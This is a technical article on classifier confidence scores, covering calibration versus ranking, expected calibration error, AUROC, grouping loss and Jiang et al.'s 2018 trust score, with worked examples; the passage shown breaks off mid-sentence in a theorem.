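# Calibrated confidence and trustworthy predictions: Jiang et al.'s 2018 argument and its tests under distribution shift

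## What calibration measures and what ranking measures

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "diseased" or "healthy" for retinal scans, or subjects for news stories. Most classifiers also give each answer a confidence score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. People use these scores to decide when to rely on the classifier. A clinic can act on the diagnoses with high scores and send the rest to a doctor. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, note that some triage systems already work this way.

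Calibration measures how closely a score's stated confidence matches the share of predictions that are right at that confidence. If a clinic uses a calibrated score, about 80% of the diagnoses marked 80% are correct. Ranking measures how well a score places right predictions above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. The clinic needs good ranking to send the wrong diagnoses to a doctor for review. A score can have either property without the other. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) argued that even a calibrated score may therefore be a poor guide to which predictions to believe, and they proposed a separate "trust score" computed from distances to training examples.

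### From raw outputs to a probability

A neural network that chooses among K classes first produces K raw outputs, or logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class. These can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$. This value, called the maximum softmax probability, is the usual baseline confidence score. If the raw outputs for three classes are 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.84.

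This arithmetic doesn't tie 0.84 to how often such predictions are right. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) also point out, in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, that the exponential grows fast, so modest changes in the raw outputs can change the probability a lot. If the first output rises from 3 to 5, the confidence goes from 0.84 to 0.98.

### Calibration and how to repair it

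A confidence score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

If a model is calibrated, 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions that share a score, so it doesn't identify which 80 are right.

No finite test set can check the condition at every c, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, averaged with each bin weighted by its size:

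$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used 15 bins of equal width in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, as do many later papers. The choice matters somewhat. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the order of individual models depended on which of several ECE variants was used, but the main conclusions did not.

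The most common fix for a miscalibrated network is temperature scaling, which divides every raw output by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities towards each other. In the three-class example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.84 to 0.63. As T grows, the confidence approaches 1/K, and as T shrinks to zero, it approaches 1. To find T, engineers take labelled examples that the network did not train on and choose the value that gives the true classes the highest likelihood, leaving the network unchanged. Dividing by a positive number keeps the raw outputs in the same order, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

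Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that no other linear adjustment of the raw outputs has this property. They also showed that the fit is easy and has a single best temperature, T, provided the held-out examples include at least one error. If they include none, the fit drives T towards zero and every confidence towards 1. When the held-out set is small, this can make an overconfident network even more overconfident. The method is now an option in the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

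### Ranking and selective prediction

The error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes how to calculate it from all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with full credit when the right answer has more confidence and half credit for a tie. Perfect separation yields 1 and guessing yields 0.5.

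The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. Bernhardt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 10,000 predictions in which two models give identical answers. The first model is perfectly calibrated by construction. The second compresses the same scores into the range from 0.9 to 1, so a prediction with a 50% chance of being right gets a stated confidence of 95%. The measured ECE is 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second, while the AUROC is 0.82 for both. A clinic could use either model to find errors if it chose a threshold suited to that model's scores.

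Bernhardt and colleagues also say that temperature scaling cannot affect the detection of errors. This is true with two classes, because the new confidence always rises and falls with the old one, but it can fail with three or more. For example, if one scan gets probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another gets 0.55, 0.44 and 0.01, the first has the higher confidence. At T = 2, the first scan's confidence falls to 0.46 and the second's to 0.49, which reverses their order. Softening spreads probability over both of the first scan's other classes, while the second scan has only one likely alternative. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, examined 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that temperature scaling changed the AUROC, mostly for the better.

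The clinic is using selective prediction when it acts on cases with high scores and refers the others. At a given threshold, coverage is the share of cases the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Galil and colleagues give the example of a small image classifier that is right about 95% of the time overall. If it rejects the least confident fifth of its predictions, it is right 99.5% of the time on the rest.

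Raising the threshold step by step traces a curve of risk against coverage. The area under that curve (AURC) is the error rate on accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, and lower is better. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out, the AURC for n test cases is the average of the error rates on the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on up to all n.

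AURC reflects accuracy as well as ranking, so it can mislead someone who needs a particular accuracy on the images a model accepts. Galil and colleagues compare two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet has better overall accuracy and better AURC, but its accuracy on accepted images doesn't exceed 95% at any confidence threshold. ViT exceeds 95% whenever it accepts fewer than half of the images, which makes it the better choice for someone who needs that accuracy.

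Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, raise a different objection to AURC, that it gives too much weight to errors made with very high confidence. AURC averages n error rates, and an error at the top of the list counts in all of them, including the first few, where it is a large share of the few accepted predictions. In a list of 1,000 predictions, an error in the most confident one adds about eleven times as much to AURC as an error in the middle. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the accepted errors by all cases instead of by the accepted cases, which cuts that factor to about two. The change substantially altered the ranking of competing confidence scores on five of their six datasets. Most of the literature still reports AURC, so comparisons between methods with close values deserve some caution.

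### A worked example with 1,000 predictions

Suppose two models each make 1,000 predictions, and each is right on 800 of them.

Model A gives every prediction a confidence of 0.80, and 80% of its predictions are correct. All of them fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Every pair of a correct and an incorrect prediction is tied, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence scores cannot help anyone find the errors.

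Model B attaches 0.99 to half of its predictions and 0.90 to the other half. Of the 500 at 0.99, 96% are right, which makes 480 right and 20 wrong. Of the 500 at 0.90, 64% are right, which makes 320 right and 180 wrong. Model B is overconfident in both halves, and its ECE is

$$0.5 \times |0.96 - 0.99| + 0.5 \times |0.64 - 0.90| = 0.145$$

Its AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong prediction in which the right one has the higher score, with ties counted as half. The 800 right and 200 wrong predictions form 160,000 pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in 480 × 180 = 86,400 of them, the scores tie in 480 × 20 + 320 × 180 = 67,200, and the wrong prediction has the higher score in the remaining 320 × 20 = 6,400. The AUROC is therefore (86,400 + 67,200 / 2) / 160,000 = 0.75.

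Now suppose the clinic's doctor has time to review 500 cases, and the clinic accepts the model's diagnoses for the other 500. If it accepts the half in which Model B is more confident, 4% of those diagnoses are wrong, or 20 errors. Model A gives no basis for choosing which half to accept, so the clinic should expect 20% to be wrong, or 100 errors. Over all thresholds, with ties broken at random, AURC is 0.20 for Model A and about 0.09 for Model B.

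Model B's bad calibration is also easy to fix. Anyone with a record of its past accuracy can replace 0.99 with 0.96 and 0.90 with 0.64. This lowers the ECE to 0. The AUROC stays at 0.75 because the order of the predictions doesn't change. Relabelling can't improve Model A's ranking, because Model A gives every prediction the same score, which holds no information about which predictions are wrong.

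Model A is an extreme case, but real systems come close to it. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports on probes, small detectors that estimate the chance of a rare fault in a language model's answers. Their ECE was low, below 0.02, but their AUROC for telling faulty cases from sound ones ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. As the paper points out, a probe that outputs the base rate for every query is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which queries to hold back. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also found datasets on which an AI system's confidence was about the same whether its answer was right or wrong.

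### The same distinction in the statistics of forecasting

Statisticians made this distinction decades before neural networks made it pressing, mostly with weather forecasts in mind. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, consider a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. This forecaster is well calibrated but useless to anyone who already knows the frequency. DeGroot and Fienberg call the missing quality refinement. Roughly, calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if adding random noise to A's forecasts can reproduce B's. The least refined forecaster always gives the long-run frequency, and the most refined always says 0% or 100% and is always right.

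They then showed how to separate the two qualities within a single score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probability they actually believe. DeGroot and Fienberg proved that every such rule splits into one part for calibration and one for refinement. The best-known case is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, write the split as follows, with $c_i$ for the confidence of prediction i, $a_i$ for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and $\bar a(c_i)$ for the share of right predictions among all those with the same confidence:

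$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - a_i)^2}_{\text{Brier score}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(c_i - \bar a(c_i)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl(a_i - \bar a(c_i)\bigr)^2}_{\text{refinement}}$$

In this form lower is better for all three quantities. The calibration part compares the label on each group of predictions with the group's true accuracy. The refinement part measures how mixed each group is, and it is zero when every group is all right or all wrong. For the 1,000 predictions the figures are:

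| | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| Model B | 0.0343 | 0.1344 | 0.1687 |
| Model B, relabelled | 0 | 0.1344 | 0.1344 |

Before relabelling, Model B has the worse Brier score, even though it is far better at separating errors from correct predictions. A reader who compared only the Brier scores would pick the wrong model for the clinic.

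Relabelling removes the calibration part of the score and leaves the refinement part unchanged. DeGroot and Fienberg proved the general result that a second forecaster who knows only the first one's record, and nothing about the weather, can score better by copying the forecasts and correcting the labels. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem of Foster and Vohra that some procedures guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run whatever the weather does, even for someone with no expertise. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything, though Foster and Hart still consider it a useful property of forecasts.

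Refinement and ranking are related but different measures. Refinement depends only on how a score groups the predictions, while AUROC also depends on which group has the higher score. If Model B's scores were swapped so that the more accurate half had the lower score, refinement would stay at 0.1344 but AUROC would drop to 0.25. The order matters for a clinic that sends low-scoring predictions to the doctor.

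### Where things stood in 2017

Jiang and colleagues built on two papers, the first of which, by Guo and colleagues, examined calibration. Work from 2005 had found neural networks well calibrated on two-class problems, and Guo and colleagues were surprised to find that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, while LeNet, an older five-layer design, had 4.9%. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. On most of their image and text datasets, the ECE was between 4% and 10%.

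Their experiments linked the problem to greater depth and width, batch normalization (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They did not claim that these factors caused the problem, but they offered a plausible mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% during part of training, while the probabilities got worse.

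Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method with thousands of parameters, raised ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the small held-out set. The success of temperature scaling suggests that the networks of that period were overconfident in a fairly uniform way. Some later designs don't have this problem. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which two newer architectures, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, were both accurate and well calibrated.

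Hendrycks and Gimpel measured ranking instead. They tested how well the maximum softmax probability of ordinary trained networks separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.97 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 0.93 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The average confidence on wrong answers was 86%, 80% and 66% respectively. These scores are badly misleading if read as probabilities of being correct, but they were still useful for finding errors because right answers tended to score higher. The networks resembled Model B before relabelling, and their results made the maximum softmax probability the baseline that any new confidence score has to beat.

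### When the data change

All of these measures describe a score on a particular dataset. Calibration is defined over a distribution of inputs and labels, and Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, held-out and test examples all came from the same distribution. That assumption fails when, for example, a clinic buys a new scanner. Researchers call any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on a distribution shift. Two kinds of shift pose different problems for a confidence score.

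In covariate shift, the inputs change but each still belongs to one of the known classes. Images from the new scanner look different, but each patient still either has the disease or doesn't. Some of the model's predictions remain right, so the score must still separate right predictions from wrong ones. In new-class shift, the inputs belong to none of the classes the model was trained on. For example, a patient might have a disease that was absent from the training data. Every prediction is then wrong, so a good score should be low for all of these inputs. A score that works well under one kind of shift may not work well under the other.

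Hendrycks and Gimpel tested examples of both to see whether the maximum softmax probability was lower on the new data than on the old. For covariate shift, they took a program trained to label parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and ran it on blog posts, where the possible labels are the same. Its average confidence on the blog posts was 93%, and the AUROC for telling blog text from newspaper text was only 0.61. For new-class shift, they trained a classifier on 15 online discussion groups and gave it posts from five others. Its average confidence on those posts was 65%, and the AUROC was 0.75. They also fed random noise to the digit classifier, and its average confidence was 91%. Even so, the AUROC for separating noise from real digits was 0.90, because its confidence on the digits was higher still.

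## 2018: the argument that calibrated confidence can still mislead

By 2018 researchers knew that deep networks tended to overstate how often they were right, and that their probabilities were still a fair guide to which answers were wrong. In the introduction to their paper, Jiang and colleagues argued that curing the overstatement would leave a worse problem in place. The passage is four sentences long and makes four claims:

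1. The raw confidence scores of classifiers are poorly calibrated.
2. Even if the scores are calibrated, their order may be unreliable.
3. In other words, a higher score need not mean that the prediction is more likely to be right.
4. A classifier's own score may therefore not be the best evidence of whether to trust it.

In this passage, Jiang et al. cite other work rather than prove their claims. To support the claim of poor calibration, they cite Guo et al. and a 2015 paper by Volodymyr Kuleshov and Percy Liang on structured prediction, where the output is a compound object such as a sequence of labels. That claim was sound for most deep networks of the time. The rest of the argument depends on the claim about order, which has weaker evidence than the wording suggests.

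### What the cited papers show

Jiang and colleagues cite three papers for the claim that a higher score need not mean a likelier right answer. In the oldest, *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (1998), Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi criticised the habit of comparing learning algorithms by their accuracy and argued for ROC curves instead. For a problem with two classes, such as diseased and healthy, an ROC curve shows what share of diseased scans a classifier catches and what share of healthy scans it wrongly flags, at every threshold on its score. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so the paper is relevant to ranking, but it contrasts ranking with accuracy rather than with calibration. It also concerns ranking diseased scans above healthy ones, whereas finding errors means ranking right diagnoses above wrong ones.

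The other two papers are about inputs designed to make a network fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's error, then shifted every pixel by the same small amount in the harmful direction. People could still easily read the altered MNIST digits, but a simple softmax classifier got 99.9% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 79%. A stronger network, of a kind that misreads about 1% of ordinary digits, got 89% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 98%. Training on altered images cut that error rate to 18%, but the average confidence on the remaining errors was still 81%.

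Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε can change the output by εmn, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this premise and found that networks are unusually non-linear in exactly the directions these attacks use. This contradicts the premise but does not affect the measured confidences.

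In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced unrecognizable images by repeatedly mutating random ones and keeping the versions that received the highest confidence for some class. In fewer than 50 rounds, a digit classifier gave 99.99% confidence to patterns that resemble no digit. On a network trained on ImageNet, regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the 1,000 classes, about the same as natural photographs. That comparison is the closest the two papers come to a test of ranking, and confidence fails it because it can't separate real photographs from nonsense if both get similar values.

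Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides up the whole space of possible images, including the vast parts that contain no training examples. An image can be far from every photograph of a starfish and still get high confidence because it lies deep inside the "starfish" region. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model could discount such images if it also estimated how common an input was. They also tried adding the nonsense images to the training data as a separate class. This cut the median confidence for new nonsense images from 88% to 12% on ImageNet, but fifteen rounds of it did not help the digit classifier.

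Both papers measured raw softmax probabilities, not calibrated ones. Recalibrating on ordinary images wouldn't necessarily have helped. If the adjustment preserves the order of the scores, an altered digit that scored higher than a correctly read one will still score higher. So the two papers show that a score can rank predictions badly on inputs unlike those used to calibrate it. None of the three papers shows a score that ranks predictions badly on data where it is calibrated.

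### What exact calibration guarantees

If a score is exactly calibrated, 90% of the predictions at 0.90 are right and 80% of those at 0.80, so the group with the higher score is right more often. The claim that a higher calibrated score need not mean a higher probability of being right is therefore too strong if taken literally.

Calibration also limits how badly a score can rank predictions. At score c, the ratio of right to wrong predictions is c to 1 − c. This ratio rises with c, so right predictions are more concentrated towards the top. The AUROC of an exactly calibrated score therefore can't fall below 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only if every prediction has the same score. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other ordering based on the score alone can have a higher AUROC, so improving the ranking requires information about the input that the score leaves out.

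A weaker version of the claim holds, and it still matters in practice. A constant score, like Model A's, can be calibrated but doesn't help find errors. A more realistic problem is that inputs with the same score can differ in their true chance of being predicted correctly.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 predictions a score of 0.90 and another 1,000 a score of 0.85. In the first group, half the predictions have a true chance of being correct of 1.0 and half have a true chance of 0.8. In the second, every prediction has a true chance of 0.85. Both groups are perfectly calibrated, yet 500 of the predictions scored 0.90 are less reliable than every prediction scored 0.85. Ranking the predictions by score gives an AUROC of 0.56, while ranking them by true chance would give 0.67. If a clinic could accept only 500 of these predictions, choosing them by score would lead to about 50 errors, compared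 with none if it could choose by true chance.

As I read it, the 2018 argument is that a user needs the probability for the case at hand, but calibration only guarantees that confidence is right on average.

### Grouping loss

Statisticians have a measure for this spread. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, credit it to a 2015 paper by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach, who split the expected value of a proper scoring rule into three parts. For the Brier score the split is

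$$\mathbb{E}[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(Q-Y)^2]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

Here S is the confidence score, and Y is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. C is the share of predictions with the same score that are right, and Q is the true chance that the prediction for a particular input is right. The grouping loss is the average squared difference between Q and C. It is zero only if all predictions with the same score are equally likely to be right.

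The grouping and irreducible parts together make up what DeGroot and Fienberg called refinement. In the example with scores of 0.90 and 0.85, the calibration part is 0, the grouping part is 0.005 and the irreducible part is about 0.104. The split between the grouping and irreducible parts depends on how much the input reveals about the correct label. If a photograph leaves no doubt about what it shows, a given label's true chance of being right is either 1 or 0. The irreducible part is then 0, and any calibrated score between 0 and 1 has grouping loss.

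A classifier can be calibrated, make the best possible decision on every input, and still have a large grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct such cases for a network with two classes. The last layer reduces each input to its position along a single direction, and the confidence depends only on that position. If the true chance also varies at right angles to that direction and the variations cancel out on average, a calibration test won't detect them. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also quote well-regarded works that blur the difference between calibrated scores and true chances, including an encyclopedia entry by Flach himself.

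Recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss. Like refinement, the grouping loss stays the same if recalibration maps each distinct score to its own new value. It increases if recalibration merges scores that had different accuracies.

Nobody can observe the true chance that a prediction for a single image is correct, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort predictions into 15 bins by confidence and use half of the data to split each bin into regions, based on the network's internal features. They then measure accuracy in each region on the other half. If accuracy differs between regions of the same bin by more than sampling noise and the bin's width can explain, they count the excess as grouping loss. The estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out differences within a region.

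They applied this to image classifiers trained on ImageNet, using ordinary test photographs and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They also tested BART, a language model, on judging whether a question belongs to a given topic. The table gives some results before and after recalibration.

| Model and data | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) |
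|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary photographs | 0.028 → 0.000 | 0.002 → 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, renditions | 0.017 → 0.000 | 0.036 → 0.039 |
| ViT L-16, ordinary photographs | 0.003 → 0.000 | 0.001 → 0.001 |
| ViT L-16, renditions | 0.096 → 0.000 | 0.044 → 0.043 |
| BART, topics seen in training | 0.026 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 0.091 → 0.000 | 0.015 → 0.015 |

After recalibration, ConvNeXt's confidence on renditions matched its accuracy on average. But its grouping loss of 0.039 means that the true chance of a correct prediction on a single image typically differed from its confidence by about 20 percentage points (the square root of 0.039), and possibly more. Some of this difference depended on the type of picture. At the same confidence, predictions were right more often than average on sketches and less often on tattoos and embroidery.

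The estimates are close to zero on familiar data. They are only weak evidence against the 2018 argument for such data, because they are lower bounds and the actual loss could be larger. The results on unfamiliar data support the argument well, but they also qualify its conclusion that a classifier may be a poor judge of itself. The regions came from the network's own internal features, so those features contained information about the network's errors that its confidence score left out.

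In general, no method can guarantee the right probability for every individual. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a compromise called multicalibration, which requires calibration within every subgroup that an efficient procedure can identify.

### When "calibrated" means a low average error

Exact calibration is an ideal. In practice, people call a model calibrated when its expected calibration error (ECE) on a test set is low. A low ECE doesn't even guarantee that groups of predictions with higher confidence are right more often than groups with lower confidence.

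Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions. It gives 9,900 of them a confidence of 0.80, and 80% of those are right. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.99, and only half of those are right. The ECE is 0.005, which most engineers would consider excellent, but the most confident predictions are the least reliable. Errors can also cancel within a bin. If half the predictions in the top bin have a confidence of 0.94 and are right 98% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.98 and are right 94% of the time, the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though the more confident half is less accurate.

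A score that is calibrated on one distribution also may not be calibrated on another, and on this point the papers on altered and nonsense images do support the argument. Suppose 500 ordinary images score 0.99 and 495 of them are classified correctly, while another 500 score 0.90 and 450 are classified correctly. The score is perfectly calibrated. If 500 altered images are added that also score 0.99 but are all misclassified, accuracy at 0.99 drops to 49.5%, well below the 90% accuracy at 0.90. Anyone with labels for the mixed data could change 0.99 to 0.495, which would restore both calibration and the order of the two groups. But the group at 0.495 would still combine ordinary images that are nearly always classified correctly with altered ones that are always misclassified.

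### Whether recalibration keeps the order

Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the trust score with calibration methods because, they said, such methods typically don't change the order of the scores, "at least in the binary case". Their survey of related work makes the same point without that qualification, which the earlier example of the two scans showed is needed.

The reason lies in the gaps $d_k$ between the top raw output and each of the others, which determine the confidence:

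$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_k e^{-d_k/T}}$$

With two classes there is only one gap, so temperature scaling can't change the order. (Methods that also add a constant to one of the raw outputs can, because they raise confidence in one class and lower it in the other.) With more classes, the temperature changes how much each gap counts, and that can reverse the order of two inputs:

| Raw outputs | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 5 |
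|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.9, −10) | 0.525 | 0.483 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.379 |

The two inputs switch order at a temperature of about 1.3, which isn't an extreme adjustment. At low temperatures, the order depends on the gap between the top output and the runner-up, which is 0.1 for the first input and 1 for the second. At high temperatures, it depends on the gap between the top output and the average of all outputs, which is about 4.0 for the first and 0.7 for the second. With two classes, the gap to the average is always half the gap to the runner-up, so both give the same order.

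Jiang and colleagues' experiments included ImageNet and MNIST, which has ten classes. Galil and colleagues later found that temperature scaling improved ranking, so a temperature-scaled probability would have been a fair additional baseline on those datasets.

### The objection to the word "trust"

The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper by Jiang and colleagues and published three anonymous reviews of it. Two were favourable. The third reviewer liked the theory but objected to the name "trust score", arguing that trust is a person's attitude towards a system and that the score takes no account of a person. The score has no fixed range, so a user who sees 1.7 can't tell whether it is high enough to act on.

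Converting scores to percentiles, as the paper's evaluation does, makes them easier to read but can lead to a different mistake. A prediction at the 90th percentile has a higher score than 90% of the others, but that doesn't mean it has a 90% chance of being right. The authors kept the name, although the reviewer still thought, after reading their reply, that the paper was onto something interesting but hadn't explained what the ranking was for or how it complemented calibration from a human point of view.

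The objection is strongest against Jiang and colleagues' proposal to show the scores directly to users. They report no experiment with users, so the paper gives no evidence that seeing the scores would help people rely on the classifier more wisely. The objection is weaker against their proposal to send doubtful cases to a human. If a doctor has time to review 500 scans and every error is equally serious, the clinic needs the scores only to rank the scans. Even without probabilities, it can aim for 95% accuracy on the scans it accepts by choosing the threshold that achieves this on past cases with known diagnoses. The same records would let it convert trust scores into probabilities, which answers the point about percentiles.

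Other decisions need probabilities from the start. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, point to decisions in which the cost of an error varies from case to case. Suppose a review costs €100, and two scans each have a calibrated confidence of 95%. If an error would cost €1,000 on the first scan and €10,000 on the second, the expected costs of accepting the diagnoses are €50 and €500. The clinic should therefore accept the first diagnosis and pay for a review of the second. It couldn't make this distinction from a ranking by confidence alone, because the two scans have the same rank.

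Grouping loss affects these decisions too. In the earlier example, half of the predictions marked 0.90 have a true chance of 0.8 of being correct. If an error costs €1,000 and a review costs €150, the expected cost of accepting a prediction at the stated confidence is €100, so the clinic accepts them all without review. That is the best policy for someone who knows only the score, and the forecast of the total cost is correct. But the true expected cost is €200 for half of the cases, and a score that identified them would let the clinic review them and save an expected €50 on each.

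## 2018: how the trust score works and what the first experiments found

A network's confidence can leave out information about which of its predictions are wrong, so Jiang and colleagues looked for it in the training examples. Their trust score compares an input's distance to training examples of the predicted class with its distance to examples of the nearest other class. If a classifier labels a scan healthy but the most similar scans in its training set all show disease, the score is low, however confident the classifier is.

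Jiang and colleagues explain in their code repository that the trust score needs only labelled examples and the classifier's "hard predictions", meaning the class it chooses for each input. The score doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so it works with classifiers that give no probabilities. Two classifiers that choose the same class for an input also get the same trust score, provided both scores use the same training examples and features.

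### The two algorithms

The first algorithm removes the most isolated training examples. A mislabelled example can lie in the middle of another class, where it would make wrong predictions look well supported. The algorithm takes three steps for each class:

1. For each example x in the class, find $r_k(x)$, the radius of the smallest ball around x that contains k examples of that class, counting x itself.
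2. Find the smallest cutoff ε such that at most a fraction α of the class's examples have a radius above ε.
3. Keep the examples with $r_k(x) \le \varepsilon$.

A large radius means that an example has few close neighbours. The remaining examples of class ℓ, written $\hat H_\alpha(\ell)$, estimate the class's high-density set, which is the densest region containing a share 1 − α of its examples.

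The second algorithm computes the score. For an input x and a classifier h that predicts the class h(x), let $\tilde h(x)$ be the nearest of the other classes. The trust score is

$$\xi(h,x) = \frac{d\bigl(x, \hat H_\alpha(\tilde h(x))\bigr)}{d\bigl(x, \hat H_\alpha(h(x))\bigr)}$$

where d is the distance from x to the closest remaining example of the class. A score of 1 means that the two classes are equally far away, and a score above 1 means that the predicted class is nearer. If the score is below 1, some other class is nearer, so a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would disagree with the prediction.

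Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 in their experiments and chose α by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out parts of the training data. They measured distances either between the inputs or between a neural network's internal features for them.

### A worked example on a line

Suppose a laboratory sorts samples into classes A and B by a single measurement. Class A has eleven training examples, ten evenly spaced from 0.1 to 1.0 and an outlier at 5.0. Class B has ten, evenly spaced from 4.45 to 5.35. A new sample measures 5.02, well inside class B's range, but the classifier predicts A.

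Without filtering, the nearest example of A is the stray, 0.02 away, and the nearest example of B is at 5.05, 0.03 away. The score is 0.03/0.02 = 1.5, so the prediction looks sound.

With k = 3 and α = 0.1, the radius in the main group of A is 0.1 for most examples and 0.2 for the two at the ends. For the stray it is 4.1, the distance to the example at 0.9. The filter may drop at most 10% of the eleven examples, which allows one, so the cutoff is 0.2 and the stray is removed. The filter may also drop one example from class B, but it removes none because the two at the ends tie for the largest radius and dropping both would exceed the limit. The nearest example of A is now at 1.0, and the score falls to 0.03/4.02, or about 0.007.

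| Classifier's answer | Score without filtering | Score with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.67 | 134 |

With two classes, changing the answer replaces the score with its reciprocal, so the stray point would also have given a low score to a correct answer of B.

The filter removes isolated examples whether or not they are mistakes. If the sample at 5.0 was a correctly labelled case of a rare form of A, removing it makes the score worse for other cases of that form. Three such cases close together would have survived the filter, because each would have had k = 3 examples within a small radius.

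### Settings that change the score

The released code, copied in *trust score imported* from the Italian research institute ISTI-CNR, differs from the published algorithms in two ways. The filter is off by default, and the code measures the distance to the second-nearest example of each class instead of the nearest. In the laboratory example, the second-nearest example of A is at position 1.0, a distance of 4.02 from the input, and the second-nearest example of B is at position 4.95, a distance of 0.07. The answer A therefore scores 0.07/4.02, or about 0.017. This catches the error without filtering, but would fail if there were two stray examples side by side.

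The score also depends on the units of measurement. Multiplying every feature by the same number leaves the score unchanged, but rescaling one feature changes its weight in the distance. For example, recording a tumour's size in millimetres instead of centimetres makes differences in size count ten times as much. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for a later implementation, warns that nearest-neighbour methods may be unsuitable when features have very different scales.

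### How many examples the filter needs

Three of the paper's four theorems are about how well the filtered examples represent the true high-density set. The error is the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the other set. A small value means that every kept example is in or close to the true set, and that every point in that set is close to a kept example.

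Theorem 1 applies to data that fill a space of D dimensions. It assumes that the density changes at a regular rate near the edge of the high-density set, described by a number β, and that the set isn't arbitrarily thin anywhere. With high probability, the error for n examples is then at most

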